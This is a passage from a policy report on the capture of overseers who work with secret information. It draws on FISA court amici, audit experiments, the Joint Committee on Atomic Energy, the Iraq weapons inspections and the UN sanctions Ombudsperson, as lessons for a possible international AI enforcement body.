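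Amici see more than almost any other outside expert. The law entitles them to the application, relevant precedents and any other material the judge considers relevant to their work. If the judge agrees, they may discuss the case with other amici on the list. But they must be eligible for classified information, and they can see it only as far as national security allows. The government may also withhold privileged material from them. They cannot appeal a ruling, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress could simply give them that right, because the Constitution normally requires an appellant to have suffered an injury.

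The two surveillance courts, one of which hears appeals, rarely appoint an amicus. In 2024 they made seven appointments, involving five people. The lower court received 352 applications that year, so an amicus took part in at most about 2% of them. Judges never found that year that an appointment would be inappropriate, so the number was small because they seldom thought a question was new or significant.

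Advocates have sometimes won. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search Section 702 data for Americans' messages. The judge disagreed but ordered the FBI to report some of those searches. In 2018 another judge accepted amici's arguments that the FBI's search procedures were inadequate. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI had to start keeping better records. According to ODNI, in January 2025 the court appointed an amicus to examine a surveillance technique the FBI wanted to use, then refused the application for lack of probable cause.

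These cases do not prove that the amici changed the judges' minds. Judges appoint them when a question is already difficult, so refusals should be more common in such cases anyway. To measure the effect, the court would have to assign amici to some routine applications at random. That might also catch factual errors, because an application full of mistakes but free of new legal questions is now unlikely to get an amicus. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to bring amici into more sensitive cases and let them see more material, but the bill never became law.

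Congress changed the rules again in 2024, requiring the court to appoint an amicus whenever it reviews Section 702 procedures, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Amici should, where practicable, be expert in both civil liberties and intelligence collection. The court must normally rule within 60 days of appointing them. The leaders of Congress and of its intelligence and judiciary committees may attend the court's hearings or send staff, which lets one group of cleared overseers observe another.

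Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told Congress that the same law had narrowed the issues amici may address and tilted their selection towards former government personnel. Requiring experience of intelligence collection would tend to have that effect, since few people acquire it outside government. The five amici appointed in 2024 already included David Kris, who had run the Justice Department's national security division, but also Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo when it fought a surveillance order in secret. Despite his government background, Kris had criticised the FBI's reforms after the Page case as insufficient when the court asked him to assess them in 2020.

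### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

Congress has to renew Section 702 every few years, and in 2026 it failed to agree. The section expired on 12 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The surveillance continues because, as EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) explains, the court approved the programme in March for another year, and such an approval outlasts the statute. Unless Congress restores the section, the court will hold no more annual reviews for an amicus to join.

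Several proposals would strengthen the court's outside advice. A bill before the U.S. Congress covers the appointment of amici, their access to information and the accuracy of applications. It would also require a written record of the Justice Department's dealings with the court, which might let later auditors see what judges asked about a draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026), a proposed amendment, also covers amici. In April, the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) highlighted a new court opinion that, according to the Center, revealed continuing FBI violations.

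Two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, have pressed for renewal of a warrantless surveillance programme before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), privacy advocates said the two were defying the voters. Neither neglect nor party loyalty can explain their position, since both work hard on intelligence and want to renew a Republican president's surveillance powers. They may have adopted the agencies' outlook, or they may have read the files and concluded that the programme saves lives.

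## What experiments and surveys show about inspectors and auditors

Himes and Warner may support warrantless surveillance because the agencies won them over or because they found the evidence convincing. An experiment could in principle show which reason is more common among overseers. Researchers would assign seats on an intelligence committee by lottery, wait a few years, and then ask the winners and losers to judge the same secret file. Nobody appears to have tried anything like this with the overseers of a secret agency.

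Party leaders would not give up control of the seats, and the agency would not open its files to those not chosen for them. There are also so few overseers that one or two unusual people could swing the result. The Senate committee that investigated the CIA's interrogations had 15 members, and the surveillance court has 11 judges.

Even with more overseers, researchers would struggle to know whose judgements were right. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, describes the usual solution of scoring many judgements together. If generals give themselves a 70% chance of winning each of many battles, they should win about 70% of them. But important events in national security are rare, officials seldom say exactly how confident they are, and the most important judgements are often classified. The officials in the study were overwhelmingly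 overconfident. If overseers are similar, their confidence in a programme is poor evidence that it is sound.

Pollution auditors, bank supervisors and nursing-home inspectors are more numerous than security-cleared overseers, and outsiders can sometimes check their work. Studies of them can test individual steps in the argument about capture, but none tests the whole argument.

### Trust in secret information

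Ellsberg thought that people who read secret reports soon stop listening to anyone who does not. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested whether people assume information is better when it is secret, which could explain this.

In the first of three experiments, participants decided how strongly to recommend foreign political candidates with mixed records. One, for example, had handled a border dispute well but was apparently a crook. Some participants read that the damaging facts were classified and the flattering ones public, and others read the opposite. On a scale from one to five, the average recommendation was 2.53 when the damaging facts were classified and 3.01 when the flattering ones were classified.

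In the second experiment, 56 undergraduates at the University of Colorado read two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They rated the papers more highly when the researchers presented them as secret. The researchers summarised their work in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times, and added that people also tend to think a decision is wiser when it is based on information labelled secret.

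The experiments show that the secrecy label influences people, but not that it misleads them. If secret reports are better sourced on average, it is sensible to give them some extra weight.

Students reading a "secret" paper for the first time may also be more impressed than a senator who has sat through years of briefings. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports that studies with more experienced participants have had mixed results. Pedersen and Jansen gave invented scenarios to intelligence students and professionals, who also gave secret information more weight than open sources, though the effect disappeared when the problems were simpler. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, found no such effect among professional analysts who were shown only facts about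 a piece of information, such as how reliable its source was. Experience may have protected the analysts, or secrecy may impress people only when they have some content to read.

People can also dislike secrecy and still be persuaded by the secrets officials disclose. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, survey respondents generally disapproved of governments negotiating in secret, especially when the aim was to avoid criticism at home. But *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which reports two national survey experiments, argues that selective disclosures by unnamed officials can raise support for military action, because people infer that the policy is working. A senator could resent the rules on Tidewrack, the invented router programme, and still overrate what officials reveal about it.

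Nearly every document at a Tidewrack briefing is secret, so the label cannot lead a senator to give one slide more weight than another. It could lead the senator to give the agency more weight than an outside critic who has only public sources. Pedersen and Jansen's result suggests that this would matter most on complicated subjects, where the senator most needs the critic.

### Dependence for work and pay

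In the bribery model, an overseer keeps quiet because the party it oversees has something to offer. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were in that position because the plants they audited chose and paid them. From 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

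In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. They randomly picked about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions for a reformed system that ran for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

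Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also tested plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of airborne particle readings exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

| Plants | Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | Engineers' particle readings just under the limit |
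|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

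Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that those under the reformed system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The reform therefore changed how firms reported, not just which firms did the audits.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. But the bonus began at every reformed plant in the same season, so this part of the evidence is not experimental.

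The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that dependence on the inspected party can corrupt auditors' reports and that better incentives can largely fix the problem. It applies most directly to a cleared consultant who needs the agency's goodwill to get the next contract. It applies less to most cleared overseers, who depend on the agency for information but not for their jobs. The auditors also had good reason to know that their figures were false, whereas an overseer may sincerely believe a slanted briefing.

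The repeat readings would be hard to copy for Tidewrack. An engineer can test a chimney a few days after the auditor, but a second team would need Tidewrack's raw logs, which the agency holds. Horowitz did this kind of check when he audited FBI surveillance applications, but he had access to the FBI's files.

A 20% chance of a check may also deter auditors better than it would deter overseers. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents ten readings faces an 89% chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them, while an overseer hiding a single scandal faces only a 20% chance of a check. At 20%, the agency in the earlier bribery example would still find it worthwhile to buy the overseer's silence.

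Even accurate reports are useful only if the reader can act on them. Gujarat's regulator could, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. If a committee learned how many American messages Tidewrack really collects, it could try to withhold money, but it would need the votes of colleagues who may not know the programme exists.

### Shared identity

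In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) looked for signs that overseers come to see themselves as members of the group they oversee, an idea of Kwak's that changing an auditor's pay does not test. They gave an anonymous questionnaire to 254 supervisors at the two Dutch institutions that oversee the financial sector, one of which, the central bank, employed both researchers. The supervisors said how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". They also reported how long they had worked in the sector and how they thought their boss would rate their work.

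Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it slightly more. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, supervisors who identified with the industry more expected lower performance ratings, by about 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra identification. Among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession, identifying with the industry did no detectable harm.

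Supervisors who identified with the banking sector expected worse performance ratings only when compared with supervisors equally attached to their profession. Without that adjustment, the correlation between identification and expected ratings was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The adjustment matters because supervisors attached to the sector also tended to be attached to their profession, and professional attachment went with better ratings.

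The survey also did not measure leniency. The researchers asked whether supervisors carried out their duties adequately, and a boss who shared the banks' outlook might approve of a lenient supervisor. Because the answers were anonymous, the researchers could not compare them with real evaluations or decisions.

An earlier Australian survey did look at enforcement. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) studied nursing-home inspectors and found three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes faced in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. An inspector with one of these attitudes did not necessarily have the others.

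Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. But past employment in the industry did not predict whether inspectors identified or sympathized with it. Both were more common among inspectors who hoped to work in the industry later. Attitudes and job histories explained little about how toughly inspectors enforced the rules.

If committee staff resemble these inspectors, an aide who hopes to return to the CIA would be more of a worry than one who has left for good, and the McClatchy count of former intelligence employees measured the less important part of the problem. Experience can also make an overseer better at the job. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues note that the expertise of supervisors hired from banks may improve enforcement, even as their old friendships threaten it.

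The finding that inspectors' attitudes are only weakly linked to enforcement is the most reassuring one for secret oversight, but it may not apply there. A nursing-home inspector can walk through the building and talk to residents, so a sympathetic inspector could excuse neglect only by ignoring what is in plain view. An aide examining Tidewrack mostly sees figures prepared by the agency and has to judge whether they are worrying, which sympathy can influence more easily.

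Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave over time, which is another possible explanation for why veterans are lenient. If an agency started with 100 new overseers, half of them tough, and each year 20% of the tough ones and 10% of the others quit, about 16 tough and 30 softer overseers would remain after five years. The tough share would fall from 50% to about 36% without anyone changing their mind. A researcher who found that veterans were gentler than newcomers could easily mistake the effect of these departures for socialization.

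### Whether capture lasts

Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a lasting trait from an old job. They therefore considered it a mistake to restrict hiring from the industry or later moves into it. The Gujarat experiment seems to support them, since the same firms reported differently when their incentives differed.

In Veltrop and de Haan's Dutch survey, supervisors who had worked in the financial sector still identified with it after they left. Veltrop and de Haan also cite a study by Cohen that used real decisions rather than survey answers. It examined US Federal Communications Commission decisions between 1955 and 1974 and found that commissioners with industry experience were more supportive of the industry throughout their careers.

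The findings disagree partly because Veltrop and de Haan measured attachment, while Duflo and colleagues measured what auditors reported. An attachment may last for years and affect decisions only when the evidence is unclear or nobody is checking. That would also fit the Australian survey, in which attitudes differed but did little to explain enforcement.

The Gujarat auditors are also a poor test of whether sincere loyalty fades. They were writing false reports for paying customers, and Kwak would expect anyone who sells a decision to change sides for a better offer. Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm's reports under the two systems. Since a firm could send different employees to different plants, the comparison does not prove that any individual auditor changed.

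On present evidence, an overseer's conduct seems easier to change than their sympathies. This is less encouraging for cleared overseers, because their situation changes so little. An aide may hear about Tidewrack from the same officials in the same room for years, with no outside check and no other source. Even if the aide's leniency depended entirely on that situation, it would last as long as the job.

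### Rotation, random assignment and pooled pay

Gujarat's old system barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Reformers often suggest this kind of rotation to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect. False reports were common in Gujarat anyway, presumably because the plant also chose the next firm. Nobody compared these plants with others that had no limit, so rotation may still have done some good, but it was plainly not enough while plants chose their own auditors.

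Veltrop and de Haan reject rotation, arguing that supervisors' attachment to the sector does not change with years of service. In their own regression, however, longer-serving supervisors identified with the sector slightly more, a statistically significant association of 0.14. This is a small argument for rotation if long service increases attachment, but not if supervisors who like the banks simply stay longer. Veltrop and de Haan surveyed supervisors only once, so they cannot tell which explanation is right, and they did not examine what happens when a supervisor moves from one bank to another. They also cite a warning from the economist Dal Bó that term limits may make regulators more lenient by making them worry about their reputation with future employers.

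Rotation is also difficult in secret work because each replacement needs a clearance, access to the compartments and time to learn the subject. The replacement may also rely more heavily on briefings than the person who left.

Veltrop and de Haan prefer to strengthen supervisors' professional identity through training and professional associations. This would not require an agency's permission, but their evidence comes from the same self-reported ratings. Cleared overseers are also few and usually cannot discuss their cases with colleagues elsewhere. Their association could teach inspection methods but could seldom examine how a member had handled a real programme.

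Random assignment and pooled pay are better supported by evidence, but only as part of a package. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor cannot do the work if the fee does not cover its cost, and a generous fee without checks leaves room for bribes. Pooled pay would change little in the US Congress, which already pays its own staff. It would matter more for outside consultants, or for the staff of the British committee, whom the Cabinet Office has employed.

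An intelligence committee could adapt the Gujarat system by keeping a pool of cleared engineers and lawyers, paying them from its own budget, and assigning them to programmes at random. A second examiner could repeat a sample of the work from the original records. Under the present American rules, however, the agency could refuse to admit a particular engineer to Tidewrack. Unless the committee could overrule such refusals, the agency would regain much of the power the Gujarat plants had lost to choose their own examiners.

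## Lessons from atomic energy, weapons inspection and UN sanctions

An intelligence agency can deny a committee's engineer access to compartmented information. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme from 1947, found it much harder to keep anything from its congressional oversight committee. That committee had nearly everything reformers want cleared overseers to have, but it still ended up promoting nuclear power.

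UN weapons inspections and sanctions raise problems that a national committee does not face. Weapons inspectors in Iraq needed secrets from governments that had their own plans for the country. The Security Council freezes the assets of suspected terrorists based on evidence the suspects may not see. A global AI enforcement authority would probably have to deal with a subject few outsiders understand, rely on intelligence from its member states, and impose penalties based on secret evidence.

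### A committee that knew as much as its agency

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in a single law. The commission's five members controlled both civilian and military nuclear work, and Representative Clare Boothe Luce called their powers dictatorial. Davis (2004) suggests in *9/11 Commission Recommendations* that this unease may explain why Congress accepted such a strong joint committee to oversee the commission.

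Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee. Atomic energy bills went to the committee, and its members settled any differences between the House and Senate versions. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". From 1951 the commission could not exchange secret nuclear data with another country until the proposal had been before the committee for 30 days, and Congress later applied this rule to other decisions. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to inform to the Defense Department's nuclear work.

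The members also had the time and help to use these powers. They had about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees ten. They had no term limits and did not have to give up another committee seat to serve, so few left. The committee was the opposite of a modern intelligence committee on Zegart's measures of bills, experience and staff.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew much more about the country's nuclear arsenal than other legislators did. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

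The intelligence committees have the same legal right to be kept informed as the Joint Committee had, but they have gained much less from it. The Joint Committee insisted on hearing about decisions before the commission made them, and it fought officials who withheld information. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chair in 1953, withheld some, arguing that he was also the president's confidential adviser. After years of conflict with the committee, he declined a second term. His successor, John McCone, won its approval only after assuring members that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

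### How expertise turned into enthusiasm

Davis draws heavily on a 1961 study by Harold Green and his co-author Rosenthal, who thought the committee's most unusual feature was its "positive sense of mission". Its members believed in nuclear technology and wanted more of it. From late 1949 they urged a "willing but cautious" commission to expand. Observers have credited them with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it. They also defended the commission's budget against House appropriators, once by keeping the Senate in session until dawn.

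Some members were uneasy about this. Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. When Symington arrived, the committee's closeness to the commission and the Pentagon shocked him. The influence of Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of nuclear submarines, especially disturbed him.

Rickover's efforts are the best evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Most of the committee's enthusiasm does not fit their definition, because the committee often pushed an agency that wanted to go more slowly. The committee did not depend on briefings either. But other legislators who might have asked whether reactors were safe enough, or worth the money, had to rely on a committee already convinced that they were.

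The Joint Committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout in 1957 and on reactor safety in 1973, so its members knew about the dangers. Yet its critics became effective only after the subject was no longer entirely secret. Once commercial reactors were producing electricity, people could object to them without a clearance. Safety groups argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. In 1976 Common Cause, a campaign group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

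The House took away most of the committee's power in January 1977, and both chambers voted that August to abolish it. The president approved the law in September (US Congress, 1977). According to OpenJurist's *TITLE 42*, the energy secretary and the new nuclear regulator must instead keep the ordinary committees responsible for their work informed.

This history shows that expert overseers can still side with the agency they oversee, but it does not show that their expertise was the cause. Legislators who already liked nuclear power may have sought seats on the committee, and with no term limit they could stay for decades. Nuclear power also had wide support in the 1950s, so the committee may have been doing what many voters wanted.

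The committee's monopoly on information is at least as plausible a cause. By 1974 so many legislators felt poorly informed that the committee voted unanimously for a bill to inform them better. Hosmer explained that the bill would require the committee to report annually to all members, according to a White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. A second expert committee with the same access but no mission to promote reactors might have corrected the first.

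In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A senior Republican aide told Roll Call (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004) that a joint committee would "weaken oversight, not strengthen it", and doubted that the original had been very effective.

### Spying through the Iraq inspections

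Sterling Cole, who had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, left Congress to become the first head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Member states founded the agency in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council sent the agency to dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The Council also set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

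These inspectors were the staff of an international enforcement body, and the Security Council was supposed to oversee them. They were not cleared overseers like a Senate committee, because they were checking a hostile government.

UNSCOM had no satellites or spies of its own. Governments lent it people, equipment and photographs from spy planes. One of its leading inspectors, Scott Ritter, had been an intelligence officer in the US Marines until shortly before he joined, as he told Yale Oral History.

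Iraqi officials often seemed to know where the inspectors were going next. In February 1996 UNSCOM therefore began secretly eavesdropping to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons, according to a press report that Global Policy Forum reposted. Ritter had persuaded Israel's intelligence service to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. British specialists deciphered the recordings, officials told TIME.

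Eavesdropping on the units that hid weapons was arguably part of the inspectors' job. But the governments that supplied the listening equipment also learned about the security forces around Saddam Hussein. According to a 1999 Washington Post article that Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the United States monitored those forces' coded radio messages on and off for nearly three years.

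An American system took over in March 1998, and only a few Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, argued that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians would have killed the operation. He may have been right, since France and Russia had business interests in Iraq. But the restriction created a compartment inside a UN body that excluded most of the governments responsible for overseeing that body.

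A separate operation by American technicians is much harder to defend. UNSCOM's cameras at suspected weapons sites sent back pictures by radio. The technicians who maintained the system hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. They did this without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes unrelated to its mandate, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, which summarised a Washington Post report. American officials would not comment directly.

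Some accusations went further than the evidence. Ritter claimed that CIA officers on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in 1996, but CBS News noted that he did not prove everything he alleged. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, denied that his organisation had helped anyone spy. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, found the evidence of spying convincing, according to press reports excerpted by the Institute for Public Accuracy. Butler and Annan could both be right if the spies had hidden their work from Butler.

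Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and they left that December, shortly before American and British bombing began. The press reported the revelations in the following months, so they did not end the inspections, but they gave Iraq a respectable reason to keep the inspectors out. The Arms Control Association thought the reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors' absence also hurt the United States. By 2000 the CIA was reporting that it was hard to assess Iraq's weapons accurately without inspectors on the ground, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000).

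The UN changed the rules for the next inspectorate, which Hans Blix led. Its inspectors were UN employees rather than people on loan from governments. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but gave them none in return. When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they visited many sites that intelligence agencies had suggested. Blix later said that they had found something at only three of those sites, and nothing related to weapons of mass destruction.

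The IAEA was just as willing to contradict governments that gave it intelligence. Early in 2003 the United States gave it letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, consulted outside experts, and told the Security Council in March that they were not authentic. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of the earlier inspections, argues that the agency destroyed Iraq's nuclear capability in 1992 largely in spite of American intelligence, which suggests that inspectors are not helpless without spies.

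Both inspectorates depended on governments for secrets but did not adopt their conclusions. They could visit a site or examine a letter to check whether the intelligence was right, which a senator at a briefing usually cannot do. Their independence gave them no power over the strongest member states, and the United States and Britain invaded Iraq that month.

### What the IAEA's board can see

The IAEA's regular inspections are less dramatic than those in Iraq, but they are a closer model for a permanent authority. A board of 35 member states governs the agency. Most of these states are subject to inspection, so they help govern the agency that inspects them.

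Under the standard agreement between the agency and a country without nuclear weapons, inspectors must protect commercial secrets and anything else they learn in confidence. They may give the board only as much specific information about a country as the agency needs to do its job. The agency may not publish even summary figures on a country's nuclear material unless the board and the countries concerned agree. There are good reasons for these limits, since a company would not want its rivals to learn how its enrichment plant works, and a detailed description could help someone build a bomb.

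As a result, the board learns about a country mostly from the reports of the agency's director general. A delegate from the United States can compare these with American intelligence. A delegate from a small country with no intelligence service usually has nothing to compare them with, and has to trust either the agency or a powerful ally.

At a closed meeting in February 1993, staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its board American satellite photographs suggesting that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste sites. The board demanded access to the sites. Ordinary members could judge some of the evidence for themselves, but only because the United States had allowed them to see it. North Korea objected to the use of another country's intelligence and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

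Secret evidence can also be unfair to the accused. By 2008 the agency had documents from several governments suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a warhead. It had received many of them only in electronic form, and it was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries, and an expert testing that claim would have wanted the originals.

Countries have some influence over who inspects them, because the International Atomic Energy Agency needs their consent to each inspector. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. This power to reject inspectors resembles the American government's power to refuse clearances to congressional staff. The agency's board can discuss repeated refusals, so other governments at least see the dispute.

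### The Kadi judgments

After the attacks of September 11, the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Every UN member must freeze the assets of anyone on the list and refuse them entry. A government proposes a name, often based on secret intelligence, and a committee of the Council's 15 members decides whether to add it. At first, a listed person had no independent body to appeal to, and any one member of the committee could block a removal.

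Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the UN sanctions list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets, and he sued in its courts. Neither he nor the EU institutions had seen the evidence against him. A lower court ruled in 2005 that European judges had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council required.

The EU's highest court disagreed in 2008. It held that European measures must respect European rights even when they carry out UN decisions, though it did not claim authority over the Security Council. Kadi had been unable to defend himself or get an effective hearing, so the court struck down the measure against him. It left the freeze in place for three months to let the EU correct its mistakes.

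The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and sanctioned him again. In 2013, the court rejected this as well. It held that judges must check whether enough evidence supports at least one of the stated reasons. If officials say that the evidence is too sensitive to give the accused, the judges may examine it themselves. If officials withhold it from the judges too, the court must decide without it. Nobody had produced evidence for the allegations against Kadi, so he won.

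Under these rulings, a government that withheld its evidence from the European court would lose its case, whereas an agency that withholds a document from an intelligence committee normally continues its programme.

### The Ombudsperson's record

The Kadi case threatened the whole system because European courts could have kept striking down sanctions. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the sanctions list. According to the Charity & Security Network, the office has powers to gather information and to deal with petitioners and governments. The first Ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, a judge. The committee removed Kadi from the list in October 2012, after her office reviewed his case and before his final victory in court.

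The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, questions the petitioner, and reports to the committee on whether the listing still has a reasonable and credible basis. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless all 15 members vote against it within 60 days or one of them refers the case to the full Council. As of May 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the United Nations.

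The Ombudsperson's office publishes running totals of successful requests in its regular reports, including United Nations (2016) and United Nations (2021). The latest total cited here comes from *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, by Richard Malanjum, a former Malaysian chief justice who became Ombudsperson in 2022.

| Period | Requests decided | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
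| Up to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 81% |
| Then to December 2021 | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| Then to September 2024 | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| All | 102 | 71 | 70% |

A 70% success rate differs in meaning from the surveillance court's approval rate because each removal reverses a decision the committee had made, which is good evidence that the office has not simply defended the committee. The rate also suggests that many listings could not be justified when the evidence was reviewed independently, although someone who has since cut ties with al-Qaeda may deserve removal even if the original listing was right.

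The decline since 2016 has several possible causes. The weakest listings may have been removed first, or governments may have begun to supply better evidence. The office might also have become more cautious, but 14 cases are too few to show it. The unbroken record of accepted recommendations is also ambiguous. The committee may respect the Ombudsperson's judgement, or an Ombudsperson may avoid recommendations that the committee would reject.

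Most of the relevant secrets belong to governments. By September 2024 the Ombudsperson's office had 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information, plus one for a single case. In the two cases it completed in the preceding six months, seven governments did not answer its requests. The United Nations reported in 2021 that one government had told the Ombudsperson it would prevent an in-person meeting with a petitioner, so the Ombudsperson spoke to the petitioner by video.

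This dependence does less damage than it would in an intelligence committee, because missing evidence generally helps the petitioner. Malanjum wrote that once a petitioner has given reasons for removal, governments must supply information if they want to defend the listing. A government can still share a misleading selection of its files, but it cannot defend a listing just by withholding information. The petitioner, who knows more about their own life than the Ombudsperson does, can also point out mistakes. Since 2024 petitioners have received a redacted copy of the full report on their case instead of a summary.

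The UN secretary-general appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the committee whose decisions the Ombudsperson reviews. The UN's vacancy notice for the post, *Ombudsperson, Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee*, offered an initial 12-month contract, with possible extensions up to a total of five years. An Ombudsperson hoping for an extension could have a reason to avoid upsetting the UN, though the five-year limit removes that reason in the fifth year.

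Malanjum said that UN officials increasingly let him manage his own staff, but that "full autonomy has not been achieved". The Ombudsperson had no deputy to protect the staff's independence if he left. A UN cash shortage made it hard to arrange trips to interview petitioners. Malanjum also had to remind governments not to "influence or coax" him towards an outcome.

Powerful people can get off the sanctions list without going through the Ombudsperson's office. In 2025 the Security Council removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister by passing a resolution, as the Sanctions Monitoring Board notes in *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2025). Yassine Chekkouri, by contrast, waited 14 months for removal after his request reached the committee in June 2023. The office received no new petitions in the six months to September 2024, and Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, suspected that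 one reason was that some listed people did not know they could appeal.

The office also depends on the Council to renew its mandate, which runs out in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. The chairs of the Council's sanctions committees manage requests for removal. In 2026, members took so long to agree on these chairs that the delay put "significant strain" on the committees' work, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*.

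### Capture by the body and capture by a member state

| Case | Who held the secrets | Who chose the people doing the checking | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | The commission and the Pentagon, which shared them with the committee | Leaders of Congress | Other legislators, mostly without the facts; later, critics of visible reactors |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | A few governments, mainly the United States and its allies | The secretary-general chose the head; governments lent many of the staff | Iraq and other Council members, once the press had reported the spying |
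| IAEA board | Inspected countries, agency staff and governments with spy agencies | Member states | Inspected countries, and board members with their own intelligence |
| UN Ombudsperson | Governments that proposed or investigated the names | The secretary-general, after consulting the sanctions committee | The listed person, with a redacted report, and sometimes a court |

The Ombudsperson has the least secure job of the four and one of the clearest records of disagreeing with those it checks. The main difference seems to be that each case the Ombudsperson reviews involves a named person with a strong reason to object. The Joint Committee had far more power and better information, but for most of its existence nobody outside it could argue with it on equal terms. These four examples suggest that technical skill and job security are not enough without an informed opponent, though they cannot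 prove that such an opponent matters more than either.

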